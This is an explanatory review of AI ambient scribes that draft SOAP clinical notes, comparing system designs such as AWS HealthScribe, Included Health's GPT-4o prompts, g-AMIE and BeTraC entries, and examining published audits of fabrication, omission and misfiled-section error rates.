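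AWS suggests using the tags to "show specific portions of the transcript" on screen. The note is a separate file with its own six sections: the reason for the visit, the current illness, symptoms elsewhere in the body, earlier conditions, the assessment and the plan. It has no section for examination findings, although the transcript has a tag for them. Each sentence of the note has evidence links, which are the ID numbers of the transcript segments it summarizes. Clicking on "Kidney blood test in two weeks" could therefore bring up utterances 9 and 10.

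According to an AWS (2025) service card for the November 2023 version, the software transcribes the speech, extracts speaker roles, transcript segments and medical terms, and then generates the note with its evidence links. AWS doesn't say whether the model that writes the note uses the tags. On scripted visits, the notes reached an F1 of 72%, a score that combines how many of the clinicians' facts a note included with how well the conversation supported what the note stated. AWS also warns that the evidence links are predictions and can be wrong.

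Amazon launched a broader product, Connect Health, in March 2026, according to TechRepublic's *AWS Launches Amazon Connect Health for AI-Powered Healthcare Administration* (2026). AWS now recommends it to customers who want its latest documentation tools. *Ambient documentation*, AWS's guide to its scribe, states that the software can classify dialogue segments, but the transcript file it describes contains only speaker roles. Templates appear to have replaced section tags.

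A clinic can choose one of seven ready-made templates, two of them SOAP notes, or write its own instructions for each section. The instructions can set a section's length and style, and what to write when information is missing. AWS reports that notes follow the layout of a well-designed template 97.7% of the time, but this figure doesn't measure whether their content is accurate.

A template can introduce errors. AWS's example for the Subjective section ends its list of body systems with "All other systems negative unless noted above." Doctors often write this line themselves. But in the invented visit, nobody asked about the woman's heart, stomach or mood, so a note that followed the example literally would record answers she never gave.

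Connect Health can also use up to 10 kilobytes of background text about the patient, such as earlier notes and a medication list. If the list includes the patient's lisinopril dose, the note can include it even if nobody mentioned it in the visit. Evidence links then point to either the transcript or the background text. The software writes the patient's summary from the finished note, not the transcript, so the summary should agree with the note, but a mistake in the note will pass into the summary.

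### One prompt per section

Morse, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *A Custom-Built Ambient Scribe Reduces Cognitive Load and Documentation Burden*, describe a scribe that the American telehealth company Included Health built for its own clinicians. All seven researchers worked there. The scribe does not label utterances. It sends the full transcript to GPT-4o three times in parallel, with a different prompt for each part of the note:

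- the history of the present illness
- recent medical encounters and vital signs
- the assessment and plan.

Each draft then goes back to GPT-4o with a checking prompt, bringing the total to six calls. Half of the notes are ready within 14.4 seconds.

The clinician writes the Objective section, because it depends mostly on observation and physical examination. The scribe does record vital signs, but it puts them under Subjective. In the invented visit, "128 over 78" would appear there, and the doctor would have to type "lungs clear". The history prompt covers drugs that the patient has taken for the current symptoms, not a full medication list, so the ibuprofen might not appear, depending on whether the model treated the sore knee as part of the complaint.

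The prompts set the strictest rules for the plan. The model may include only what someone explicitly said in the visit, with the exact dose if available, and must write that the patient received no plan if there was none. For each diagnosis, it lists the supporting evidence and then the plan, which is close to Weed's original idea of one plan per problem. The checking prompt is much narrower. It covers unsupported negatives, such as "denies fever", and removes statements that a topic didn't come up, but it doesn't cover doses or drug names.

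In a published example based on a mock consultation about diarrhea, the note advised rehydration solutions "like diarrohide", which doesn't exist. The patient instructions, which GPT-4o wrote separately from the same transcript, correctly named Dioralyte. Separate drafts can help catch such mistakes, but only if someone compares them.

Three language models used as judges preferred the scribe's notes to expert-written ones in 84% to 100% of 32 mock visits. The comparison covered only the history section, and the experts' notes were in terse clinical shorthand, so this isn't strong evidence that the scribe writes better notes than doctors.

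In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Google researchers Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested g-AMIE, which interviews patients by text without giving medical advice. A SOAP-note agent then writes Subjective and Objective, followed by Assessment and Plan based on them, and finally a message to the patient. It uses constrained decoding, which restricts the model's output to a fixed structure. A physician sees the transcript, the four editable sections and the message side by side, and decides whether to send the message.

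The order reflects how Vedadi and colleagues treat the sections, with Subjective and Objective as summaries and Assessment and Plan as inferences. In an ordinary visit, a scribe summarizes all four because the doctor has stated the diagnosis and plan aloud. With g-AMIE, no doctor was in the conversation, so "cough probably due to lisinopril" would be the software's own proposal. If the Subjective section left out the lisinopril, the model would be less likely to name it as the cause in the Assessment.

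In 60 simulated cases, independent physicians rated the system's unedited notes higher than notes by nurse practitioners, physician assistants and early-career doctors who worked under the same restrictions. The Subjective section was less complete than the others, which is a weakness because the system builds the rest of the note on it.

### Systems of 2026

Some newer systems skip the transcript. *The Beyond Transcription Challenge* (Chun, Garcia Perera and colleagues, 2026) describes BeTraC, a competition in which teams had to produce SOAP notes directly from audio. No transcript or other text could pass between components, and teams could use only openly available models of limited size. The training and main test recordings were synthetic. One language model wrote the conversations, speech software voiced them, and another language model wrote the reference notes.

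The official score, Concept F1, compares the set $G$ of medical concepts in the generated note with the set $R$ in the reference note:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,|G \cap R|}{|G| + |R|}$$

The score averages this over all visits. It compares sets of concepts for the whole note, so it doesn't account for where a concept appears or what the note says about it. This is a serious gap for a contest in writing SOAP notes. A note with the losartan stopped and the lisinopril started would score the same as the correct one, and so would a note that listed the ibuprofen under Plan.

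The organizers partly filled this gap by also having a language model judge the notes. Two of their untrained baseline systems had almost the same Concept F1, 0.326 and 0.318, but the model rated 5% of the statements in one system's notes as unsupported and 19% in the other's.

The TalTech team won both tracks, scoring 0.543 among models with up to 6 billion parameters and 0.563 among systems with up to 36 billion. The team's paper, *Robust Summarization of Doctor-Patient Conversations* (2026), describes training Voxtral, an open speech model, first on example notes and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards better outputs.

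Dkhissi, Vielzeuf and colleagues (2026) built the SOAP sections into the network in *JYVA at BeTraC*, the fourth-placed entry among the smaller models. They added a component with 96 learned queries, vectors that each extract particular information from the audio, and trained 32 for Subjective, 32 for Objective and 32 for Assessment and Plan together. In the invented visit, the Subjective queries should pick up the cough and the ibuprofen wherever they come up, without a step that labels utterance 2 or utterance 8. The language model receives the queries' output followed by the ordinary audio signal, so it still gets the whole recording.

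This entry scored 0.5005. The team's comparison on validation data with the same base model trained without the queries is more informative. With the queries, concept F1 rose from 0.47 to 0.51, and the share of visits whose notes had an unsupported claim, an unsupported number or a similar defect fell from 15.5% to 7.5%. The team counted these defects by matching words, so those percentages are rough. Extra training on lists of medical concepts may also explain part of the gain. The organizers' judge found unsupported statements in this system's notes at a rate of 2.1% on recordings of people acting out consultations, against 0.2% on synthetic speech.

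*ASCRIBE* (Kalavantavanich, Ponarchar and colleagues, 2026) prompts a language model to rate the facts in a Thai transcript by importance before it writes any section. The model lists each fact, quotes brief evidence for it, and assigns it one of six levels of clinical significance. It then writes the SOAP note using both the list and the transcript. "The patient takes ibuprofen most days" would probably be rated as affecting treatment, because the doctor replaced the ibuprofen, and the parking would be rated as irrelevant.

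On 44 real visits to a Thai clinic, the method raised the share of GPT-5.4's statements that the transcript supported from 92.5% to 98.3%. The notes covered 74.6% of the facts in the three most important levels, up from 64.3% with a standard prompt. About a quarter of those facts were still missing, though a doctor may have left some of them out too. Those levels do not include advice and referrals, which can matter a great deal to the patient. Language models did the scoring, and the team had checked them against only one physician.

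Some models have a built-in reasoning mode, in which they work through a problem at length before answering. *When Reasoning Hurts* (Faisal, 2026) tested three such models on 326 synthetic or acted conversations with this mode on and off. With reasoning on, GPT-5.4's score, an average of seven measures of similarity to a reference note, fell from 0.515 to 0.454. The scores of DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma-4-E4B each changed by less than 0.01.

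Similarity to a reference note can be a misleading measure of quality, since the ASCRIBE prompt also made GPT-5.4's wording less like the doctors' notes while making its facts more complete. But Faisal also had two language models grade the notes against the conversations, and they scored GPT-5.4 about 0.8 and 1.1 points lower on a five-point scale when it reasoned, which is harder to explain by wording. No clinicians rated the notes. Faisal also did not score the sections separately, so the loss could be spread evenly across them or be mostly in the Plan.

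Kalavantavanich and colleagues found a smaller and more mixed effect when they prompted models to reason step by step. GPT-5.4 improved slightly, while Gemini 3.1 Pro made more unsupported statements. Although one study tested a built-in mode and the other a prompt, together they suggest that listing facts with their evidence is a safer way to prepare a note than open-ended reasoning.

### What explicit labels still add, and what they cost

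Explicit labels make a note easier to trace back to the transcript. In Cluster2Sent, the writing model receives only the utterances in one cluster, so the evidence link is a record of its input. The sentence may still be wrong, but the link can't point to utterances the model never received. HealthScribe predicts its links along with the sentence, so both can be wrong. ASCRIBE falls in between, because its model quotes evidence for each fact but then writes from the whole transcript, so a sentence in the note may not come from a listed fact. The section queries in the BeTraC entry produce vectors, which reviewers can't read. These differences don't show whether links help doctors catch mistakes.

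Sections also let developers treat each part of the note differently. Included Health could leave Objective to the clinician and apply stricter rules to the plan, and a Connect Health customer can set the format of each section. Neither needs labels on utterances for this, because the prompts and templates already name the sections. However, separate sections can contradict each other. Krishna and colleagues describe a visit in which the doctor asked about chest pain twice, once about the present and once about the moments before a fall. Their system wrote each sentence independently, so the note both confirmed and denied chest pain without specifying when.

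Labeling errors do the most harm when the labels decide which utterances the writing model receives. In the pipeline comparison, replacing the network's choices with the annotators' raised Cluster2Sent's score from 57.5 to 66.5. Mistakes in picking and grouping utterances therefore lost about as many points as the whole design had gained over Conv2Note. For prescriptions and therapeutics, the network found only 38% of the noteworthy utterances, and 41% of those it picked were right. Ramprasad and colleagues similarly warned that their own results assumed people had picked the utterances correctly.

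Putting utterances in the wrong subsection can do more harm than leaving a line out of the note. When T5 received remarks unrelated to the subsection, it sometimes wrote what usually appears there, such as that the patient didn't smoke or had had a flu shot. In one case, it received utterances about an old leg fracture for the medications subsection and wrote "xarelto", a blood thinner that they didn't mention.

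Such a pipeline can't recover an utterance that the network misses. If the network overlooks both utterance 9 of the invented visit and the patient's "Blood test in two weeks, okay", the kidney test is lost before the note is written. A large language model that reads the whole transcript may also overlook the test, but the words are still in its input.

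## How often are machine-written notes wrong?

Published error rates vary widely. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, gives a range of 1.47% to 61.6% for fabricated content alone. Some models write better notes than others, but much of the spread comes from what researchers count and how much proof they require before calling something an error. An August 2026 audit directly measured the effect of the standard of proof.

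### One note in three

*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial scribes, A, B and C, on the same 142 consultations. In 57 of them, real British clinicians saw actors playing patients, and another 45 were simulated American clinic visits. The team wrote the other 40 and deliberately put details that scribes tend to mishandle into 30 of them. Scribes B and C received audio, while scribe A received the transcript and wrote two notes per visit in different formats. Three notes were missing for one visit, leaving 565 in total.

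Claude Opus 5, a language model, read each note and transcript twelve times. Eleven passes each covered one known kind of error, such as a wrong dose or a missing fact, and the twelfth covered anything else. The model proposed 13,678 errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. A panel of two models, Claude Opus 5 again and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, was then told to refute each of these if there was any defensible way to do so, and GPT-5.4 settled disagreements. The panel refuted about nine in ten, leaving 618.

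The 618 findings came from 177 notes, or 31.3% of the total. Separate passes often caught the same mistake, so the team estimates there were about 265 distinct errors, roughly one and a half per affected note.

The largest group, with 111 findings, concerned allergies and medication. One note halved a dose of paracetamol. Another replaced the ibuprofen that a patient took for menstrual cramps with nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, but the note recorded a definite allergy to aspirin, which might lead a later doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack.

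Another 93 findings were invented names and sexes. One patient gave his name as John Smith but was recorded as a 32-year-old woman, and another, whose name was inaudible, was recorded as "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. Scribe A often left out the diagnosis the doctor had just given the patient, while B and C replaced "yesterday" with a calendar date. Some notes described examinations during telephone calls, and others omitted advice such as staying off work. In one visit the doctor proposed a thumb splint and immediately withdrew the suggestion, but two of the scribes recorded it as treatment given.

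### How far to trust the figure

None of the scribes had a patient record, which in many clinics would supply the name, sex and date. If invented identities and dates aren't counted, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%. The share for a scribe connected to the record could be different, because a record might also prevent some medication errors, and nobody tested what the products do when the record and the conversation disagree.

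The planted traps did not inflate the overall rate, since the team's own scripts had the lowest rates, 18.3% with traps and 13.5% without. Leaving those scripts out would raise the overall rate to about 37%. The British mock consultations had the highest rate, 43.4%. No real patients took part, and real visits are longer and messier than any of these conversations.

The products also differed, with errors in 21.3% of notes from Scribe A, 40.4% from B and 42.3% from C. Fox and colleagues warn against treating this as a ranking, partly because A did not have to process audio. A supplied half of the notes, which lowered the overall error rate. If each product were weighted equally, the rate would be about 35%.

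Two clinicians checked samples of the panel's work without knowing its verdicts. A physician on the team upheld 20 of 21 findings, and an independent clinician upheld 12 of 12 others. The samples were small, so the true share of correct findings could be below 80%. The clinicians also reviewed 13 possible errors that the panel had rated important but rejected, and judged all of them to be real errors.

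Between them, the clinicians rejected only one item in 46. The panel may have thrown out many real errors, which would make 31.3% too low, or the clinicians may have tended to agree with any alleged error they saw, which would make the 20 of 21 result less reassuring. The samples contained no deliberately false allegations, so they can't show which explanation is right.

Fox and colleagues work at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI and stands to gain if clinics decide that their scribes need outside checking. The team used none of Composo's commercial products in the study and published its prompts, its verdicts and all 618 findings. It withheld the scribes' names and the notes, so other researchers can repeat the method but can't check the figures for each product.

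### The same notes under a different instruction

Fox and colleagues also tested how much the instruction to refute had shaped their result. They took 115 of the notes, with 1,295 candidate errors, and had Claude Opus 5 judge the candidates again, changing only the instruction. The original, strict instruction told the model to reject a candidate if it was clinically immaterial, if it reflected a normal documentation habit, or if the model was uncertain. The new, lenient one asked, "would you flag this back to the person who wrote it?" and told the model to count even minor or arguable errors. "Strict" and "lenient" describe how the model treats candidate errors, so the lenient instruction is harder on the note.

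| Reviewer | Instruction | Candidates upheld | Notes with at least one error | Findings per note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% | 1.05 |
| GPT-5.5 | Strict | 17.8% | 54.8% | 2.00 |
| Full panel | Strict | 10.3% | 27.8% | 1.17 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% | 8.90 |

Suppose a scribe's note for the invented visit gave the losartan dose as 100 milligrams and left out that the cough was worse at night. Reviewers following either instruction would count the wrong dose as an error. A strict reviewer could dismiss the missing detail because it wouldn't change the diagnosis or treatment, while a lenient one would probably count it. If the dose had been right, the note would probably have an error under only one of the instructions.

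The lenient review upheld all 134 findings that the panel had kept from this sample and added 889 more. The gap of 70 percentage points is a steadier measure than the eightfold increase in upheld candidates, because a rate that starts at 9.3% can't rise much more than tenfold.

The measured error rate also depended on the model. With the same strict instruction, GPT-5.5 alone flagged twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5 alone. The full panel's rate matched Claude's, largely because the tiebreaker agreed with Claude in 531 of the 812 disagreements across the study. A team using only GPT-5.5 would have reported errors in more than half of the notes instead of a third.

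Neither end of the range is the true rate. The 96.5% comes from one model judging errors it had proposed itself. The two clinicians' verdicts on the refuted candidates were closer to the lenient standard, but they reviewed only 13.

Other groups have found similar swings. Fox and colleagues report in *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) that a research team at a documentation vendor changed only its definition of a fabrication. When the team began to accept clinically reasonable inferences as supported, the share it flagged in the same SOAP notes fell from 35.2% to 9.1%. A note on the invented visit might say "ACE inhibitor cough". A literal checker would flag the term because nobody used it in the visit, but a doctor would accept it because lisinopril is an ACE inhibitor.

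Fox and colleagues also cite two 2026 preprints by Bergman and colleagues. In one, a vendor's study of its own product, an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the AI notes, while clinicians working unaided found them in 6.2%. In the other, ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors were genuine. Their agreement was only 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so clinicians' judgments don't provide a settled standard either.

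A strict standard also changes which errors appear common. The panel upheld 32.2% of the accusations about doses and measurements and 24.6% about fabricated content, but only 6.1% about omissions. A reviewer can check a dose against the transcript, but to call something an omission, the reviewer must decide what the note should have contained.

Fox and colleagues had a model examine 40 of the refuted omissions. It judged that 26 concerned facts that were unimportant or not needed in that kind of note, 10 concerned facts that appeared elsewhere in the note, 3 were real omissions that the panel had wrongly refuted, and 1 concerned a fact that nobody had said. If the invented note lost its Subjective line about ibuprofen but the Plan still included "Acetaminophen in place of ibuprofen", the panel would probably not count an omission. This helps explain why omissions made up only 23.1% of the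 panel's findings but well over half of the errors in other audits.

### What the other audits counted

Reviewers who agree on every error can still report very different rates, depending on what they count. Suppose the note on the invented visit gets the losartan dose wrong and leaves out "No fever or sputum", but is otherwise correct. Reviewers could report that there are two errors per note, that 100% of notes contain an error, or that 50% of errors are omissions. They could also report that 12.5% of the note's sentences are wrong (one of the remaining eight), or that 10% of the transcript's utterances are missing from the note (one of ten).

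The lowest published error rates are measured per sentence. For *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) ran 18 experiments with GPT-4, each on 25 consultations, mostly from the British mock set that Fox and colleagues later used. Asgari's whole team worked for Tortus AI, a company with its own note-writing product. They recruited 50 doctors and had two of them check each note against its transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements.

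The doctors found unsupported content (fabrications) in 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.47%). They also marked 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%) as relevant but missing from the note. They judged that 44% of the fabrications and 17% of the omissions could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. The serious fabrications were most common in the Plan section.

A rate of 1.47% sounds tiny, but a note in this study had about 29 sentences. If each sentence had the same independent chance of being wrong, the share of notes with at least one fabrication would be

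$$1 - (1 - 0.0147)^{29} \approx 0.35$$

Errors probably cluster in difficult visits, which would lower the share of notes affected. But an error rate of 1.47% of sentences could still mean that a quarter or a third of notes contain a problem. The omission rate also looks small because it is calculated over the whole conversation, including greetings and asides, but it amounts to nearly four missing sentences per note.

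The 18 experiments included good and bad designs, so their average doesn't describe any one product. In one experiment, GPT-4 listed the facts in the transcript and then wrote the note from that list. Compared with an ordinary structured prompt, this raised serious fabrications across the 25 notes from 4 to 25 and serious omissions from 24 to 47. Kalavantavanich and colleagues later succeeded with a list of facts, but they used newer models that still had the full transcript when writing the note.

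In *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025) tested four commercial scribes and one free one on recordings of 14 simulated visits. They graded each note against a list of key facts that two clinical experts had drawn up for the visit. On average, 26.3% of these facts were missing or wrong, or about 16 errors per note. Omissions made up 76.3% of the errors. The best product missed or misstated 16.7% of the facts, and the free one 46.1%.

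About three errors per note could have caused moderate or severe harm. In the worst case, a doctor treating pneumonia with sepsis ordered immediate hospital admission and a named intravenous antibiotic. The free scribe wrote that the doctor would consider admission and would start antibiotics only if tests confirmed an infection.

Anderson and colleagues also found that the four commercial scribes made about 14 meaningful transcription errors per visit, but only a fifth of these affected the note. The language model probably corrected some of the rest from context, and others may have concerned things that didn't belong in the note. Only 36% of the key facts were correct in all five scribes' notes, so an audit of one product is weak evidence of another's accuracy.

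Biro and colleagues (2025), as summarized by Fox and colleagues, had medical residents read scripted visits aloud to two products and then look for errors in the notes. Omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's. Anderson and colleagues put the study's average at 2.88 errors per note, less than a fifth of the figure from their own study, although both studies counted errors per note in simulated visits. The gap may be due to the grading method, because a checklist prompts the grader to look for every fact, while a resident reading through a note has to remember what is missing.

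*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from real visits. During a pilot with 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, participants rated 356 of their own AI drafts, usually on the same day. They found omissions in 18% of the drafts and fabrications in 11.5%, and 9.3% contained real statements that the software had misattributed or wrongly included. They judged that 5.3% of the drafts had an error that posed a serious risk if nobody corrected it. One draft told a patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the doctor's plan.

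The Davis physicians gave 68% of the drafts a perfect score, so about 32% had at least one error. This is close to the 31.3% in Fox and colleagues' study, but the match is partly luck. The physicians judged their drafts from memory, without a systematic check against a recording. A doctor who has forgotten a remark can't notice that the draft left it out, so the true rate was probably higher. The physicians were also volunteers, and most rated fewer drafts than the pilot's organizers had asked for.

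Some audits rate notes instead of counting errors. In *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues (2025) tested six products on four standardized visits. They rated all six products' notes good to excellent on a three-point scale, but no product was consistently free of errors.

The table shows which of these figures share a unit.

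| What the figure counts | Results | Can they be compared? |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with at least one error | Fox and colleagues 31.3%; Taylor and colleagues about 32% | Loosely. One used a strict AI panel and the other used doctors' memories. |
| Notes with at least one omission | Fox and colleagues 15.4%; Taylor and colleagues 18% | Loosely, for the same reason. |
| Errors per note | Biro and colleagues 2.88; Anderson and colleagues 16.4 | Hardly. The unit is the same, but only one used a checklist. |
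| Omissions as a share of all errors | Fox and colleagues 23.1%; Biro and colleagues 54% and 83%; Anderson and colleagues 76.3% | Only between products in the same study. |
| Key facts missing or wrong | Anderson and colleagues 26.3% | Only between products in the same study. |
| Note sentences with fabricated content | Asgari and colleagues 1.47% | Only between experiments in the same study. |
| Transcript sentences left out | Asgari and colleagues 3.45% | Only between experiments in the same study. |

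### Are notes written by people any better?

People make mistakes in notes too, so an error rate for automated scribes means little without one for doctors. Fox and colleagues had no human-written notes for comparison. Asgari and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Moramarco and colleagues, which found about 1 error and 4 omissions per human-written note of a mock consultation, compared with 3.9 errors and 6.6 omissions per note from BART, an older language model.

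Asgari and colleagues argue that their best GPT-4 prompts beat those human figures. One prompt produced 3 fabrications and 54 omissions in 25 notes, or about 0.1 and 2.2 per note. But different reviewers counted the errors in the two studies, and changing reviewers can change a rate severalfold. The prompts were also the best of 18 designs, and the team had tuned them on the same kind of consultation it used to score them.

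The team's own clinicians also wrote notes from the transcripts, and reviewers checked these in the same way as GPT-4's. The clinicians' notes had slightly more fabrications but fewer omissions than GPT-4's. The review by O'Kane and colleagues cites a direct comparison that found the reverse: AI omitted less than clinicians but added more fabricated and unnecessary detail. The difference may be because Tortus's clinicians worked from a transcript, while a doctor in a clinic writes from memory, often with another patient waiting.

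Fox and colleagues describe two other comparisons in which reviewers judged AI and human notes of the same visits by the same standard, and the human notes did better in both. Palm and colleagues (2025), who have ties to a scribe vendor, found fabrications in 31% of notes from the vendor's product and 20% of physicians' notes. The vendor had no obvious reason to exaggerate its product's faults, so the gap is fairly credible. The 20% is harder to interpret, because reviewers answered a single yes-or-no question and may have counted things that the physician knew but didn't say aloud.

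Reddy and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest comparison, in which eleven AI scribes and eighteen people wrote notes on the same five standardized primary care cases. Thirty raters who didn't know who had written each note scored the human notes higher on every part of a modified PDQI-9, a questionnaire that covers qualities such as accuracy, thoroughness and organization.

Such scores don't necessarily track errors. In the audit by Anderson and colleagues, which used the standard PDQI-9, the scribe with the fewest errors had the second-lowest quality score. In an earlier study of emergency department notes, also cited by Fox and colleagues, two ratings of the same note were almost uncorrelated (0.07). Averaging the scores of thirty raters should remove much of that noise, so Reddy and colleagues' result is reasonable evidence that people wrote better notes than the scribes in those cases,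 but it doesn't show how many more errors the scribes made.

The human note-takers also worked under test conditions, and everyday records can leave out a lot. O'Kane and colleagues cite a nursing study in which the records omitted 50.5% of the patient problems that came up in conversation and 20.8% of the interventions. A scribe that misses a quarter of the key facts could still record more than some busy clinicians do. To find out, researchers would have to record real visits and check the signed human notes against the recordings, using the same checklist as for the scribes.

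## What happens when a statement is recorded in the wrong section?

A sentence in a SOAP note can be true under one heading and false under another, because readers use the heading to judge where the information came from and how certain it is. For example, "no fever" is the patient's report under Subjective but implies a thermometer reading under Objective. Readers take statements under Assessment as the clinician's judgment and actions under Plan as not yet done. In the invented visit, the kidney blood test belongs under Plan. If a scribe put it under Objective, the next doctor might search for a result that doesn't exist or assume that a colleague had already checked the result.

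A model that puts a statement in the wrong section may also reword it to fit, much as T5's sentences changed with the name of the subsection. A blood test wrongly filed under results could easily be recorded as "kidney blood test performed".

The boundaries between sections aren't exact, especially for measurements that patients take at home. The simulated cases for Google's g-AMIE included temperatures, pulses and blood pressures that patients reported. Vedadi and colleagues regarded these as objective, though the system often left its Objective section empty. Included Health's scribe puts vital signs under Subjective, while Fox and colleagues counted a home temperature listed among the vital signs as an error. Naming the source can avoid the problem, because "temperature 37.0 at home, by patient's report" is accurate under either heading.

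Some developers write the distinction into their prompts. In *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions* (2026), a paper on small language models for clinical notes, the model that corrects a draft must put every fact in exactly one section and check against the dialogue whether each action has happened. The one-section rule keeps notes short, but if the model chooses the wrong section, the right one has no copy of the fact that might alert the reader to the mistake.

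### Six kinds of error in one audit

The best error counts come from Fox and colleagues, whose audit of three commercial scribes found errors in about a third of notes. Six of their error categories concern where a statement came from, how certain it was, or the reasoning that links one section to another.

| What went wrong | Findings | Consultations | Scribes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stated diagnosis missing from the note | 53 | 22 | A |
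| History from a telephone call written as examination findings | 42 | 10 | B, C |
| Planned tests recorded as done | 32 | 11 | A, B, C |
| Options recorded as issued prescriptions or orders | 14 | 4 | A, C |
| Home or unmeasured values entered as vital signs | 13 | 4 | B, C |
| A withdrawn treatment recorded as given | 11 | 1 | A, B |

These counts include repeats of the same mistake. Fox and colleagues estimate that the 42 telephone findings represent about 13 distinct errors, the 53 missing diagnoses about 32, and the 11 findings on the withdrawn treatment only 2. The number of consultations affected is a better guide to how widespread each problem was.

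In one telephone consultation, the doctor said they would normally examine the patient at that point but couldn't. Scribe C's note still described the rash under physical examination, which presented the patient's account as the doctor's observation. Nobody had labeled which of the other consultations took place by telephone, so the ten affected calls can't be expressed as a rate.

Scribe C made a similar error with a temperature that a patient had taken at home. It listed the reading among the vital signs, as if the clinic had measured it, and changed it from 37°C to 13.7°C. A reader would probably notice that figure, but if the number had been correct, nothing in the note would have shown that the patient took the reading at home.

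Other errors recorded plans as events that had already happened. One doctor asked for an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, which the patient still had to arrange with reception. The note said it was performed in the clinic that day. In another visit, the doctor offered a choice between two antibiotics, and the note listed both as prescribed. Fox and colleagues used a model to grade the severity of each finding, and it rated 44 of the 46 findings in these two groups as critical, meaning they could plausibly change clinical action or safety. A high share was to be expected because the panel had already discarded most material it considered minor.

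The doctor suggested a thumb splint, or spica, then immediately corrected it to an arm brace. Scribe A wrote "Thumb spica applied", and some of the notes contradicted their own Plan section. Fox and colleagues could not fit the error into any published category, since the doctor really had mentioned the splint. All 11 findings come from this consultation, so they don't show how common the problem is. A SOAP-section classifier wouldn't necessarily help, because none of its five labels means "withdrawn" and it could reasonably label both the suggestion and the correction "Plan".

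The missing diagnoses are omissions, but this section includes them because they leave the Plan without its reason. One doctor told a patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, and the note included the resulting advice but not the diagnosis. All 53 findings came from Scribe A, 30 in one of its templates and 23 in the other, so the cause is probably how that product builds its notes. Weed also complained about plans without reasons in the charts of his day. If the Plan in the invented visit said only "Stop lisinopril, start losartan", a later doctor would not learn from it that lisinopril had caused a cough, and might prescribe it again or choose a related drug with the same side effect.

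A smaller group of 20 findings, from eight consultations, included advice that nobody gave. In one case, a doctor asked whether a previous doctor had discussed the risks of aspirin, and the note recorded the question as a discussion that took place at the current visit.

### Does misplaced text count as an error?

Fox and colleagues also searched every note for text under the wrong heading, whatever its content. They found 887 candidate errors, of which their strict panel of AI models upheld 46 (5.2%). In a sample of notes reviewed under both strict and lenient instructions, the strict panel upheld 4.3% of the misplaced-text candidates and the lenient reviewer upheld 88.5%. Misplaced text made up 6.7% of all upheld findings in the strict review and 18.0% in the lenient one.

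The two instructions explain most of this gap. A misplaced sentence is usually still in the note and matches something in the transcript, so a strict model can nearly always reject a complaint about its placement, while a lenient one will usually accept that the sentence should move.

The strict panel probably rejected some dangerous errors as well as minor ones. Of the 13 rejected candidates that clinicians later judged to be real errors, four went to an independent clinician, who rated them all critical. In one, the note turned a doctor's warning about meningitis into an observed rash that didn't fade under pressure, which is the dangerous kind, although the patient's rash did fade. In another, the note recorded skin findings as an examination. The other two came from notes on the same conversation, which turned a doctor's guess and an unclear "yes" from the patient into a confirmed medication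 list. Four cases are very few, and this clinician accepted every alleged error in the review. Still, all four concerned the source or certainty of a statement, which is where the strict instruction seems weakest. The panel upheld only 4.5% of candidates about plans or possibilities written as done or definite, the lowest rate of any category.

Other audits have identified misplaced text but have not established how much it matters. Ha and colleagues found errors in SOAP structure in three of the six scribes whose notes they rated good to excellent. In the study by Biro and colleagues, irrelevant or misplaced text made up 6% of one product's errors and 25% of the other's.

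AI scribes also put statements in the wrong section in real visits. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analyzed comments that doctors at the University of California, San Francisco, left on notes from Abridge's scribe. Of 50,123 visits, only 467 had a written comment. The team removed the comments unrelated to safety and used software to group the remaining 390 by topic. One group of 34 included complaints about examination findings, assessments and plans placed in the patient's history. Another group of 32 included complaints about history placed in the Assessment and Plan. Both groups also contained other complaints, such as missing information, so these aren't counts of misplaced text. The comments can't give an error rate either, because 415 of the 470 doctors left none and may have corrected errors without reporting them.

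*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a companion paper to the audit by Fox and colleagues, provides a useful test of whether misfiling matters. The test is a question in its prompt for an AI reviewer: "would a clinician form a meaningfully different understanding of the patient" from the note than the transcript supports? The table applies this test to the invented visit.

| Sentence | Wrong section | What a later reader might think | Possible result |
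|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs clear | Assessment | The doctor listened to the lungs | None; the note is only untidy |
| No fever | Objective | Someone took her temperature | Little for this cough, but more if the next doctor suspects pneumonia |
| Cough probably due to lisinopril | Subjective | The patient blames the drug | A later doctor gives the explanation less weight |
| Takes ibuprofen most days | Plan | The doctor wants her to continue | She keeps taking a drug that the doctor replaced |
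| Kidney blood test | Objective | The clinic has done the test | Nobody books it |

Misfiling does little harm when the sentence itself shows where the information came from and whether the action has happened. It is riskier when only the heading shows this. "Kidney blood test in two weeks" is fairly safe anywhere in a note, while "kidney blood test" could mean a result, an order or an old complaint.

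### Later readers and copied notes

Clinicians sometimes act on a false record without checking it. *Beyond human ears* (Topaz, Peltonen and Zhang, 2025) describes two cases involving older dictation software. In one, "normal vascular flow" became "no vascular flow", and the patient had an unnecessary procedure. In the other, an error about a tumor's location led to surgery on the wrong site. Both were transcription errors, so they show the harm a wrong finding can cause but not how often a misfiled one misleads anyone.

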